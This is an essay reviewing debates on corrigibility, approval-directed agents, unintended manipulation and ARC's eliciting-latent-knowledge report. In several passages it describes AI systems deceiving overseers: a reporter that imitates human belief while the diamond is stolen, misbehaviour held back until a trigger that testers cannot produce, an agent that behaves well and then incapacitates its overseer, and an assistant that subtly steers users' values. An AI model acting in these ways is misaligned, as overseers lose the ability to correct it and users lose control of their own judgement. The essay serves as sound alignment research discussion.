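- If training makes a model corrigible in one situation, will it stay corrigible in a new one?

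Yudkowsky seemed to have the third kind of generalisation in mind, and Christiano wrote that he didn't care about it. He had not seriously discussed relying on it for more than four years. When someone later asked about this, he said "don't care" was much too strong. He explained that he was interested in whether corrigibility carries over to new situations, but that his approach did not depend on it. He was relying instead on continued training and testing at each level of capability. In Yudkowsky's example of a person with an IQ of 1,000, overseers would have trained and tested him at 101, 102 and every step after that.

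Yudkowsky was sceptical of this as well, because he distrusted step-by-step schemes for solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve directly. Christiano partly agreed. He wrote that any safe way of amplifying an agent could probably also produce a safe but very expensive AI without amplification, and that this was "a great reason to think that amplification will be hard". His best guess was that half of their disagreement was about amplification and the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent could give a guarantee about the worst case.

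A commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* described a gentler alien example that they had discussed with Christiano. Suppose humans sincerely tried to be helpful and corrigible assistants to some aliens. Could the aliens train us well enough for us to help them significantly without causing a catastrophe? As the commenter remembered it, Christiano thought they could. The commenter had been doubtful, because we might have to know a huge number of details about alien life to avoid a disaster. They later found it more plausible, because there don't seem to be many ways to cause an existential catastrophe and we could probably recognise them in advance about as well as the aliens could. They were still somewhat worried that we might accidentally manipulate large numbers of aliens. The example also assumes that the assistants are already trying to be corrigible,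 which is the part Yudkowsky doubted.

### Checking thoughts one at a time

Yudkowsky had a third disagreement, which he considered less central. Christiano hoped that humans, or systems trained to resemble groups of humans, would supervise the individual steps of an agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could check individual steps for properties that together produce intelligence and corrigibility had already solved alignment, and could use the same knowledge to build an aligned machine directly.

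He doubted that the steps people can read contain enough of the thinking. He argued that someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it isn't generally intelligent, at least with any reasonable amount of time to think. An overseer would therefore have to approve steps such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go", which don't tell the overseer what the agent will learn. He compared the scheme to making an airplane by building birds and combining them into larger and larger platforms. In his view, combining birds won't produce an airplane unless the builders understand aerodynamics, in which case they don't need the birds.

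Christiano agreed that being able to check steps in this way would solve the alignment problem. But he denied that it would directly produce a useful machine, since a person might be able to tell which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective. A system restricted to the safe ones could be hopelessly slow. He also thought the objection rested on a misreading of his proposal, which required only that when an agent has learned how to cause a catastrophe, the overseer can get an explanation of how a given action would cause it. Getting that explanation must not be much harder than what the agent has already done. Yudkowsky's Go example remains a problem for this narrower version, because an intuition that nobody can put into words is difficult to turn into an explanation.

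### Breeding for docility

The arguments about aliens and the number 51 concern what intelligence does to a mind after training. Another concerned what training selects for. MIRI's researchers often compared training to natural selection, which failed to give humans the goal of spreading their genes. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano suggested that training an AI to be corrigible was "much closer to trying to breed a creature for docility" than to breeding it to care about one precise goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that humans could already breed a race of docile superhumans with fairly basic methods.

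The commenter who had brought up natural selection replied that the docility comparison seemed closely tied to important underlying disagreements, but the participants did not settle them in the thread. Christiano returned to the idea in 2022, in a post on where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. He wrote that people bred for corrigibility and friendliness would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He thought that if the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

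In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Its fourth chapter again relies on natural selection. Zack Davis, a blogger who shares much of their concern about AI, asked online why the book did not address Christiano's point about breeding. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee but not a technical researcher, replied, saying he spoke for himself and not for MIRI.

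Sabien used the example of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can hardly tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, but left their colour free to vary in ways deer wouldn't notice. He expected training to similarly improve AI systems on the qualities researchers measure, while they might become very strange in others. AI developers start with something much less constrained than a dog or a human, whose basic traits breeders already know, and even breeders produced bulldogs and pugs that have trouble breathing.

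Davis replied that developers also have much more control than breeders, because they can specify billions of examples of what a network should do. He asked Sabien to imagine breeding a dog to speak perfect English. Davis also disputed Sabien's claim, in an online article, that very many different systems could pass the same tests, arguing that neural networks favour simple functions and so their training is less arbitrary than it looks. In support, he cited a 2018 study that found paths between separately trained networks along which performance stayed good, and a 2022 study in which models trained on different data learned such similar internal representations that one could use another's without further training.

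Another MIRI employee answered that a preference for simple functions doesn't make a system kind, since nobody knows which simple function fits the data developers will use. Davis agreed. He didn't claim that aligning a superintelligence was easy, and thought it quite probable that everyone would die. He himself feared AI systems that train other AI systems on machine-generated data too fast for people to check the data.

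By the end, both sides accepted that the choice of training data is a serious problem, so the dispute is smaller than the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2018. If networks learn roughly what the data imply, Christiano's overseer can improve the result by improving the data. Sabien's tiger is still a good objection to relying on this alone, because an overseer who rates actions for docility can select only for the docility he can see.

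Other writers have argued for and against comparing AI training to breeding. The online essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* revises the fourth chapter's analogy, arguing that training a model for a particular task differs from raw natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, treats selection as a matter of degree. It argues that the more an evolutionary process is directed by intelligent agents, the less it resembles the kind that gave animals their drives for self-preservation and dominance, and that people who "domesticate" AI can select for docility and obedience. A critic of such comparisons has pointed out that humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, that each took a long time, and that the results are still incomplete.

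### Corrigibility as the only goal

In June 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the basin idea in a series of posts on what he called "Corrigibility as Singular Target", or CAST. He rejected Christiano's claim that corrigibility would emerge from training a system to satisfy people's local preferences, and proposed making corrigibility the system's only goal.

Most earlier designs combined corrigibility with another aim, such as curing cancer. The other aim gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, which the designers then have to counteract. Harms's agent has no such aim, though it cures cancer if its principal (the person it serves) asks it to. It preserves itself only because the principal may want to use it, and it stops doing so as soon as the principal orders a shutdown.

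Harms thought corrigibility was almost the only useful goal that an agent would not defend against change. An agent with slightly wrong human values will resist correction, but an almost corrigible agent should help people find and repair its remaining flaws. Harms, like Christiano, therefore expected a basin of attraction around corrigibility. He was much less optimistic about reaching it, because he thought people understood corrigibility poorly and were not on track to build a corrigible AGI.

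Harms's proposal gives the agent no second goal, so the agent has less reason to look for ways around deference. The proposal is a weaker answer to the part of Yudkowsky's objection that concerns training, because someone still has to train the agent to defer. A summary of Robert Wiblin's podcast interview with Harms describes the method as rewarding models for behaviour such as being willing to shut themselves down or surrender power. An agent that is corrigible for only 99% of its thinking would earn those rewards too.

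Critics of the basin argument had raised this difficulty in more general terms. One wrote that a perfect "corrigibility-meter", which could detect any loss of corrigibility and train it away, would make a beautiful argument for the basin. But nobody has one, partly because measuring corrigibility means knowing the motive behind an action. In the same discussion, a defender of corrigibility said that any goal could change as a system learns and reflects. An AI trained to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, change itself to enjoy it, and end up working constantly for no pay. The critic agreed, but replied that the basin was supposed to solve this problem for corrigible agents and that he didn't think it did.

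Experiments could help here, but Harms told Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. The summary of their conversation mentions no benchmarks, training runs or papers that test the idea, and Harms was asking for collaborators. The basin claim is about what happens over time, so measuring how often a model accepts shutdown would not be enough to test it. Researchers would have to train a model with known faults in its corrigibility, let it help design its own retraining, and check over several rounds whether the faults shrink. They would also need a way to detect the faults without relying on the model's own reports.

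## Manipulation that no one intends

An agent can mislead its overseer without trying to, and this was the main worry of some critics who largely accepted Christiano's account of corrigibility, including Alex Zhu. In the 2018 comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Zhu thought that a competent, corrigible assistant free of catastrophic failures might be enough for a good outcome, even if nobody had taught it human values. For example, its operators could have it develop a way of copying human minds into computers. The copied people could then solve the safety problem properly, and the operators could shut the assistant down.

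One crux for Zhu was whether the operators could avoid being manipulated by accident. He wrote that a corrigible assistant would never manipulate them intentionally, but that training might produce one that fits this description while more directly optimising for something else, and its advice might lead the operators towards that other thing. Zhu was very uncertain whether operators could avoid this, though he found it plausible that some would. He was more sceptical about another crux, whether amplified groups could do hard scientific work at all.

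### A helpful messiah

Zhu had explained the worry in a post earlier that year by comparing a corrigible superintelligence to a messiah. The messiah sincerely wants to help his followers, listens to their criticism, is open about his plans, and never has to force anyone to do anything. He might also decide that they should all drink cyanide, and they might happily agree.

Zhu did not expect a corrigible superintelligence to kill its users. In his story, researchers build one as the world is about to destroy itself, and it ends the crisis, cures diseases and abolishes hunger. It also lets people upload their minds to a virtual world, and nine in ten soon do. They ask it to make that world wonderful, and within a few years all of them have chosen to spend eternity in blissful meditation. A moral philosopher who is still on Earth then asks the AI to help wild animals that are suffering. The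 AI agrees that the uploaded people would have wanted this if they had thought about it before they began meditating. But it refuses, because it was built to seek their approval and they would now strongly disapprove of any interruption. It then runs quintillions of simulations of tortured beings to find out how best to keep people happy.

Nobody in the story lies, and people approve of every step that affects them. Zhu concluded that a corrigible AI would turn out well only if the people and the AI together were "metaphilosophically competent", roughly, good at working out how to answer philosophical questions, including questions about what they value. The people would have to stay sensible when their power grew enormously, and the AI would have to avoid corrupting their judgement. He was unsure whether anyone met the first condition and doubted that an AI would meet the second, even if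 it tried.

Christiano asked what this had to do with AI. He asked why people in Zhu's future, who have had far more time to think than people today, would make so much worse decisions. He said one could tell the same story about a civilisation that gradually becomes cleverer and richer without ever building an AI. Zhu answered that good ideas usually spread from reasonable people to some of the powerful, then to the rest of the powerful, and finally to everyone else. An AI could make one group so powerful that it no longer had to listen to anyone, and that group might never become reasonable.

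Zhu had also claimed that an approval-seeking AI has an incentive to turn people into yes-men. Christiano objected that his agent acts on approval of the action as proposed. Zhu withdrew the claim but kept the conclusion. He argued that present approval leaves much undetermined. An AI with a suicide bomber's values could eventually turn its operator into a suicide bomber through a series of suggestions, each of which he approves. A person who follows a long series of suggestions that he enthusiastically endorses could end up in a vast number of places, and Zhu thought most of them were bad.

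Christiano did not see what was undetermined, since "choose the action with the highest expected approval" fully specifies what to do. The rule does fix each choice once the system has a set of candidate actions and a model of the person, but two systems with different candidates or slightly different models can both earn high approval every day while leading the person in very different directions. Whether that matters depends on how reliably people notice and correct their mistakes. Zhu considered this a crux because he thought maximising approval would lead to very good outcomes by default if human reflection were robust.

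### Helping and influencing

Zhu denied that "manipulation" was a natural category. People often influence one another subtly while honestly believing they are only helping, and an onlooker might call this manipulative. He thought an AI could do the same while being completely open with its users.

Christiano replied that it does not matter what the AI thinks it is doing. He called an AI optimising its behaviour to have some effect on the person "practically the central case" that corrigibility is meant to exclude. This covers planned manipulation and, on a broad reading, manipulation that a search selects. If the AI was not optimising to influence anyone, he no longer understood what the problem was.

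Another participant gave an example that falls between the two. A user asks his AI to help him survive, and the AI converts him to a religion because church members support one another, which improves his chances. The AI has optimised its effect on him, but only to do what he asked. The participant argued that no objective standard separates manipulation from education or helpful information, so overseers have to apply their own. If they regard religious instruction as ordinary education, or simply forget to forbid it, the AI manipulates the user while sincerely trying to help him.

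### The billionaire's valet

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argued that any such standard requires knowing what the person really values. He imagined an ageing billionaire who wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums to help him decide. The billionaire will not have time to look through them all, so the valet can change the will by putting flattering photos of one grandnephew on top. It would be better for the valet to choose a representative selection, and better still to ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose photos relevant to that.

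The case becomes harder if the billionaire says he cares only about kindness but the valet knows he also likes flattery. Should the valet coax him into admitting it, if a little coaxing would be enough? If only a manipulative conversation would get him to admit it, would the valet serve him better by having that conversation or avoiding it? The billionaire might also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but badly misremember what he was like then. The valet would have to choose whether to serve him as he is, as he was, or as he thinks he was.

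In Armstrong's last version, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity but has only vague and partly conflicting ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet can stress administrative costs, the number of lives saved, or causes close to home, and each emphasis fits something the billionaire already half believes. Whatever the valet says will help shape the values by which the billionaire judges his advice. Keeping quiet would not be neutral either, because the billionaire has asked him to teach.

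A list of forbidden methods, such as threats, lies and emotional abuse, does not prevent unintended manipulation. Armstrong thought a machine could plausibly learn such a list, but the list would be pointless if the machine could persuade anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation. He concluded that corrigibility has to be defined by its outcome, which means comparing what a person ends up believing and valuing with what they ideally should. Designers who can make that comparison have mostly worked out what people value, and could have the AI pursue those values directly. But he allowed that designers might need to know only a range of acceptable outcomes, or how a person's values should depend on facts that nobody has learned yet.

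This argument is strongest in the charity example, where the billionaire has no settled view for the valet to respect. It is weaker in the photograph example, because you can tell that a selection is slanted without knowing which nephew deserves the money.

Later work has tried to make the standard precise for narrower purposes. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without "inappropriately influencing" the overseer. They formally define a variant, shutdown instructability, and show that an agent with this property shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming the user. A definition built around shutdown has to answer fewer questions than Armstrong's valet example raises, because it does not have to say how someone should form an idea of a good charity.

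### Asking the machine what it is trying to do

Christiano agreed that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely or found a training method that would ensure it. But he argued that a machine could also be judged by what it is trying to achieve, not only by how it behaves toward people or by long-term outcomes. Even if talking with his AI were pleasant, he would say no if someone asked whether he wanted it to make him value something without his knowledge.

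Christiano proposed a test in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers that it wants the user to believe X, the user replies that they do not want it to influence their beliefs in ways they do not currently endorse, and the AI changes its behaviour. If it gives a misleading answer, the user asks related questions and looks for inconsistencies. To keep up the deception, the AI has to tell more and more lies that fit together, which takes sophisticated optimisation in an obviously wrong direction. Christiano hoped that such questioning could show whether an AI was behaving corrigibly or elaborately undermining its user's understanding, with no ambiguous cases in between.

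Armstrong called this a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but did not think it helped in the charities case, where the AI has to work out the billionaire's preferences. He also thought that truthful answers could easily mislead. If asked what it was trying to achieve, the AI could say that it was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified, and "that wouldn't even be a lie".

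Rohin Shah defended Christiano by arguing that almost anything the valet might say about charities would be corrigible if he had no ulterior motive. Steering the billionaire towards administrative costs would be incorrigible if the valet did it because charities are then easier for him to compare, but not if he did it because he had noticed how frugal the billionaire is. Ideally, the valet would list the considerations he expects the billionaire to find convincing and ask which way of being convinced the billionaire would endorse. This would give the billionaire some control over how his values change. But Shah acknowledged that corrigibility would be hard to test in such a case, since the valet says the same thing whichever motive he has.

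### Whose wishes count

Wei Dai described an AI that would pass Christiano's test. It tells the user that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, he probably ought to value X, and it offers to go through the main arguments on both sides. The AI is honest, but it gives certain kinds of argument too much weight, and it presents arguments so clearly that they become very persuasive. The user can ask as many questions as he likes, get honest answers, and still end up believing in the wrong X. If this counts as manipulation, it is accidental, and the AI has told no lie that further questions could expose.

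Dai then asked whether an AI should be corrigible to the user as he was at the start or as he is now. If it is corrigible to the original user, nothing corrects it once the user has changed his mind, so there is no basin of attraction. If it is corrigible to the current user, the basin may exist, but the AI can move it by changing the user.

Christiano chose the current user and accepted that the basin moves. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in the ways they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He did not hope to rule out moral error, and people who have to settle a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without an AI.

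Dai replied that small mistakes about how someone wants his values to change could compound. Mistakes add up faster when they tend in one direction. If each of 10,000 conversations moves a person's outlook one step either way at random, he will typically end up about 100 steps from where he began. If 51% of the steps go in the same direction, he drifts about 200 steps that way on average. This drift grows in proportion to the number of conversations, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. Dai added that a user may have little idea how he wants his values to develop, in which case the AI's own tendencies largely determine how they do.

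Dai wanted an AI at least as competent in philosophy as in science, technology and persuasion, and denied that he was asking for perfection. Christiano agreed that corrigibility leaves open the problems of value drift, people's vague wishes about their own development, and competent moral help, but he considered them significantly less urgent than alignment. He suspected that the changes of the last few centuries, such as compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and declining religion, had done more than AI would to change people's values in ways they do not endorse. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than any other change in communications, because most conversations between people would eventually pass through it.

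### A hundred years in a secure box

An aligned AI's user also has to deal with other people's AIs. In his 2017 reply to Taylor, Dai worried about hostile messages and pointed out that Christiano's plans now demanded more of the humans in them. A 2012 version had placed a person in a fairly benign simulated environment to think. Dai found the change worrying because philosophy has no experiments or proofs to correct its mistakes, so people who reason about it tend to diverge, as they do in politics and religion. Showing an overseer only small pieces of a message protects him to some extent, but the user still has to deal with other people's AIs.

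Taylor answered with a thought experiment in which an AI puts some people in a secure box with food and housing. It acquires as much power as it can while keeping the box intact, and after 100 years it asks the people what to do next. They don't need to have worked out their values by then, because they can settle some questions and take another 100 years over the rest. She asked Dai what he found least satisfying about this, and whether designing such an AI would require solving any philosophical problems.

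Dai thought the box would be an attractive target. Other AIs might attack it by getting a manipulative message to the people inside, and an attacker would need to succeed only once. He also asked how anyone could explain "secure" to an AI in a way that covers every technology someone might invent in a century.

Christiano replied that guarding the box should be no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could send no messages to the people inside. The AI would need to understand what people mean by "secure" and by giving the box "meaningful control" of resources, but it would not need to answer philosophical questions in general. He thought understanding these concepts would be much easier, and that the difficulty of philosophy was no reason to think it impossible.

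Dai objected to the comparison with hardware, arguing that an AI can copy itself and check the copies against one another, spread itself across space, or redesign its software to resist attacks, while a box of human beings can do none of this. An attacker might also find a loophole in the AI's idea of security and send a message that the AI would not count as a violation. Christiano answered that the AI could protect people in the same ways once it could run them as software, so the extra danger would be temporary. He also denied that the AI would need a precise definition of security in which an attacker could find loopholes.

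Another participant doubted the last step of the plan. If the people in the box discover new principles after 100 years, an AI designed without those principles may be unable to understand their instructions. Someone replied that the AI could want whatever its humans want that day, even if they want it to step aside for a better design.

Dai eventually suggested dropping the box, because it was never meant to be realistic, and Christiano agreed. He had hoped the box would be easier to agree about than his actual proposals, but no longer thought so. On those proposals, Dai held that an AI cannot be benign if it lets hostile messages lead its user to false philosophical conclusions. Christiano replied that it can by his definition, because a malign system is one that actively optimises for something bad. He compared such an AI to a window, which "won't protect you from inputs that will drive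 you crazy" but is not malign. He hoped that an AI that was both benign and powerful would protect its user well enough and let the user put off difficult questions until ready for them.

This definition keeps the alignment problem manageable by excluding part of Dai's concern. A person persuaded by a hostile message to abandon his values is harmed just as much when his own AI is not to blame.

### How much the objection is worth

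Christiano tried to calculate how much such problems should reduce the value of his research. He compared a philosophical mistake that ruins the future with a new weapon that does so, since in either case humanity has to become organised enough to prevent the disaster. Let P₁ be the probability that it does so before anyone builds AI that would be catastrophic without his kind of work. Let P₂ be the probability that it does so before the next such danger after that. Solving AI control is then worth

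1 − P₁ if no later danger exists

P₂ − P₁ if one does

He claimed that the second figure was at least half the first. This assumes that if humanity is not organised before such AI arrives, it has at least an even chance of becoming organised before the next danger. If P₁ is 0.2, for example, his work is worth 0.8 if there is no later danger. If there is one, an even chance makes P₂ equal to 0.6, and the work is worth 0.4. But if the chance is only 10%, P₂ is 0.28 and the work is worth 0.08, a tenth of its value without a later danger.

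Dai thought that an even chance seemed "really high", and he rejected the comparison with weapons. He argued that almost every AI, aligned or not, would have reason to prevent the use of a destructive technology, whereas a philosophical difficulty would slow down only aligned AIs. They would have to wait for humans, who decide slowly, and the other AIs would use the delay to get ahead. If he was right, an AI that carefully avoids influencing its users would be at a disadvantage against AIs that do not.

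### Limiting what the machine can do

Some participants looked for ways to reduce accidental influence without first deciding what influence is legitimate, and Armstrong was working on several. Designers could make an AI indifferent to certain effects on people, so that it gains nothing by causing them. They could also train it to give informative answers, or set up rival agents that reveal whatever is wrong with a proposed outcome. He thought these methods could at best turn an AI's manipulation of people into a random walk rather than movement towards a goal. That would not be enough for an AI in permanent charge of human affairs, but it might be enough for advisers that help people work out what they value, and he compared the methods to training wheels.

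Ryan Carey made a related point to Zhu. He argued that a corrigible messiah who had poisoned a few followers would stop when told to, which removes many dangers. The remaining dangers depend mostly on whether the human gives sensible orders. Carey thought designers might protect the human's judgement by restricting the AI to a narrow domain or otherwise limiting its abilities. None of these measures seemed clearly impossible to him, especially for an AI not much more capable than its operators, but he did not claim that any would clearly work.

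Zhu called this his biggest change of mind from Carey's comments and rewrote the end of his post to reflect it. He would feel much better about an operator's chances of avoiding manipulation if the AI's abilities could be usefully restricted to narrow domains, and the outcome would then depend mostly on the operator's own wisdom. He still thought the limits would have to be strict, because even an exceptionally persuasive human might be able to damage someone's judgement. He also found it hard to imagine an AI staying within them, because he expected AI to improve very quickly once it approached human ability.

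## What the participants later changed their minds about

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky appears to have announced a change of mind about whether an approval-directed agent would manipulate its overseer. Christiano and MIRI both took up new research programmes after 2019, but this did not have to mean that their arguments had changed. Yudkowsky grew more pessimistic about the chances of success while keeping most of his arguments.

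### Where the dispute stood in 2019

In August 2019, AI Impacts asked Christiano why MIRI thought AI systems built like those of the time would be so hard to align. He said he and MIRI hadn't made much progress when they debated this. He guessed that failing to align AI would make the future 10% worse in expectation. The estimate covered only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't trying to. He said he had made the number up and would probably give a different one another day.

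Christiano said that over the previous four years MIRI had "given a lot of ground" on how hopeless the outer problem of alignment looked. Researchers divide alignment into an outer problem, choosing the right thing to reward, and an inner problem, making sure that the trained system pursues it. Since a good overseer is an answer to the outer problem, this would be a substantial concession. But Christiano gave no example, and he was paraphrasing his opponents. He added that MIRI still saw no reason why amplification would produce an aligned agent.

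Christiano accepted that adversarial training faces a formal obstacle in solving the inner problem. A system might misbehave only when it sees something it can easily check but its testers cannot easily produce. For example, it might wait for the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. It can check them by multiplying, but the testers may never find them and so never see the misbehaviour. Christiano hoped to avoid this obstacle by having testers show only that the system could conceivably misbehave, or by examining how it works inside. He said that MIRI's researchers thought neither idea addressed the essence of the problem. He didn't see how they could know what the essence was when so few solutions had been tried.

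In the same year, Wei Dai wrote in his *List of resolved confusions about IDA* that "act-based agent" had once meant a fairly simple AI that tries to do what a human would do, but that most people now used it for an AI that serves someone's short-term preferences on reflection. One reader illustrated the idea of short-term preferences on reflection with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Its long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move its network immediately suggests, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a very long search.

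Dai pointed out that an agent serving what its user would want on reflection might resist correction, even if it understood that the user wanted to be able to correct it. It might wrongly conclude that the user would want something else on reflection. This is a problem for Christiano's basin argument, which relied on the overseer wanting a correctable agent. Dai also thought it misleading to call the agent corrigible to its user, because it would serve a mixture of preferences from the user, the developer and perhaps the government.

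Another entry concerned distillation. Dai wrote that by 2019 Christiano and others usually had reinforcement learning in mind for this step, not the exact imitation that had interested Yudkowsky. He added that a description of the outer alignment problem that came with reinforcement learning was missing from the existing writing on amplification. A commenter on the *List of resolved confusions about IDA* was still unsure whether amplification was supposed to be safe because of the human starting point, the basin of attraction or the techniques for improving worst-case behaviour. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had criticised the first and Christiano had answered with the last.

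### The diamond in the vault

By 2021 Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he had founded. That December, he and colleagues published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report information it has but people cannot see.

In their example, an AI operates a vault full of devices that protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes some camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the search might find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor must take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly, but nothing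 makes it report the tampering.

This is close to informed oversight, since in both problems an overseer misjudges an action because he doesn't know something the machine has learned. The report's first solution also resembles the one Christiano suggested to Yudkowsky in 2018, in which the acting network and the explaining network share weights. Christiano and colleagues add a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will still answer honestly in harder ones.

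The report then explains how this could fail. Training might produce a direct translator, which puts what the predictor knows into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both give the same answers in every case that people understand, but when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. An AI that searches for plans with reassuring answers would then have a reason to fool people, which is the same flaw that Demski's bridge-building system had.

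Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. Suppose people mislabel ten of 10,000 examples. The human simulator copies all ten mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator is marked down for answering those ten correctly. Christiano and colleagues cited Yudkowsky as considering this the core obstacle, but they thought it more tractable than he did. They suggested, among other things, penalising an answer only if people judged it clearly worse than an alternative, so that honest answers would rarely be penalised. They were more worried that training might produce the human simulator even if the data were perfect.

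In 2018, Christiano had offered shared weights as an example of how to give an overseer enough insight, but he now explained in detail why they might not be enough. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published soon afterwards to invite solutions, called the problem unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy ARC's researchers had considered, they could describe a model that would give clearly bad answers even though it had learned enough to give better ones. They did not claim that such models would arise in practice. Christiano and colleagues had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. In ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, researchers were still trying to distinguish a safe diamond from one that only looks safe.

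The example also departs from the original approval rule. Hugh was supposed to rate each action, preferably one small enough to understand, whereas the vault's owners rate the predicted results of actions they cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that people could avoid the danger by not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their consequences, but feared that such systems might work so well that somebody would build them anyway. Christiano had also cited competition in 2019, when he told Dai why he would not rely only on the overseer's foresight. Christiano and colleagues do not concede in the report that the original rule would lead to manipulation, but their new programme has to work without one of that rule's main protections.

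### Manipulation that no one could recognise

The narrow version of ELK is meant to reveal plain facts, such as whether people are alive or a camera is working. In an appendix to the report, Christiano and colleagues wrote that it would not reveal subtle manipulation, because it cannot distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand from ordinary chance. In 2018 Christiano had hoped to expose a manipulative assistant by asking it what it was trying to achieve. He and his colleagues did not mention that test in the appendix, and proposed not asking the AI about subtle manipulation at all.

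The argument depends on subtle manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips shows you a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, after thinking it over, you decide to devote your life to paperclips, and you can't find anything wrong with your reasoning. But you might have seen many other advertisements instead, and beforehand you had no strong preference among them. After nearly any of the others, you would think a world full of paperclips was a bad outcome.

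The AI should therefore use the average rating given by these possible selves. Suppose there were 1,000 possible advertisements, and you would rate the paperclip world 0.1 after seeing any of 999 of them, but 0.9 after the one you actually saw. The average is 0.1008, so the marketer has gained almost nothing.

Christiano and colleagues themselves raised a serious objection to averaging a person's possible selves. People can think only under fairly special conditions. If most possible mixtures of gases in the air would slowly drive people mad, the average self would be mad too, and the AI might treat madness as the proper result of reflection. They suggested giving more weight to conditions like those people are used to, which requires the AI to recognise which changes matter.

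This approach deals with manipulation that someone has carefully selected, but it helps much less with the gradual influence that worried Zhu and Dai. If every AI adviser gives certain arguments slightly too much weight, the same bias affects nearly all of a person's possible lives, and averaging does not remove it. The report describes a process in which each person delegates decisions to a slightly wiser future self, and it acknowledges that small errors like these at each step could make the process go wrong. Christiano and colleagues thought people face essentially the same risk without AI, as Christiano had told Zhu in 2018.

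Christiano and colleagues kept one part of the original defence almost unchanged. An AI seeking good ratings from future people might get them more easily by making those people easy to satisfy than by helping them. The report therefore separates the people who evaluate a possible future from the people who live in it, so that changing the inhabitants cannot raise the score. Hugh's advance rating worked the same way, because he judged the brainwashing before it could affect him. Christiano and colleagues thought the idea could probably work, but they noted that people from one future might have different preferences from anyone in the future they were judging.

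### Christiano's estimates in 2022

In June 2022 Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, partly in reply to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. His first point of agreement was that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. He also agreed that there may be no strong consensus about the danger until the risk in any given year is already meaningful, and that the world might respond unproductively even with a consensus.

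Christiano was more hopeful about other people in his 2019 interview, where he said that a clear case that alignment was extremely hard would persuade many of them not to build the systems. It is harder to tell how much his numerical estimates changed, because they measured different things. The 22% he gave in April 2023 was the probability of an AI takeover, while the 10% he gave in 2019 was the loss in the expected value of the future from one kind of failure. His continued defence of breeding for docility suggests that his position on training changed little.

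On 11 December 2022 Christiano discussed his expectations with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company in London. He described a planning AI whose decisions people evaluate with help from a supervising AI. Both would be parts of one network and see the same data. He said this could fail in two main ways. The evaluations might not be good enough, or the planner might behave well only to pursue its own aims later. He said his work concerned cases in which the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use when it answers questions. This is the problem of informed oversight, and he was working on it five years after he and Yudkowsky had argued about the million predictors.

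Alfour doubted that checks on a single system would be enough, because an AI that takes notes, uses tools and works with other systems might think in ways that nobody could find by examining any one network. Christiano agreed that, in principle, such a combination could deliberately disempower everyone without any one network representing that it was doing so. When Yudkowsky had earlier made much the same argument about a bureaucracy of well-meaning people, Christiano had granted that aligned parts can carry out unaligned work, so this was not a new concession.

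Christiano still expected experiments to provide warnings. In the scenario he found most persuasive, an AI behaves well while an overseer can correct its cheating, then incapacitates the overseer once it is clever enough, with no earlier failed attempts. He hoped that researchers could produce this behavior in a laboratory and that leading companies would slow down when they saw it, perhaps by a year or two in the bad cases he considered typical. If systems did hide their aims, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study this in advance. He also thought the warnings could fail because the companies might delay only briefly, the deception might never appear in the laboratory, or training might remove it only where human evaluators could detect it. Such training would stop working once a system could outwit the evaluators.

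Alfour expected much less from such warnings, because a capable system would wait to rebel until it was strong enough to succeed. This resembles the disagreement about the agent that spends 1% of its thinking on whether to rebel. By 2022, though, Christiano thought that experiments might show the same sudden betrayal.

### What Yudkowsky kept and what he gave up

Yudkowsky ended his 2018 essay against amplification by praising Christiano, though he didn't believe that the proposal worked. In MIRI's copy, he recommends "throwing as much money at Paul as he says he can use" and wishes that Christiano could use more. He thought that the idea of trustworthy imitation might prove vital at some point. He admitted that he couldn't name a MIRI paper that worked to align an AGI, and he considered it unusual for anyone to have a thought that squarely addressed even one of the difficulties.

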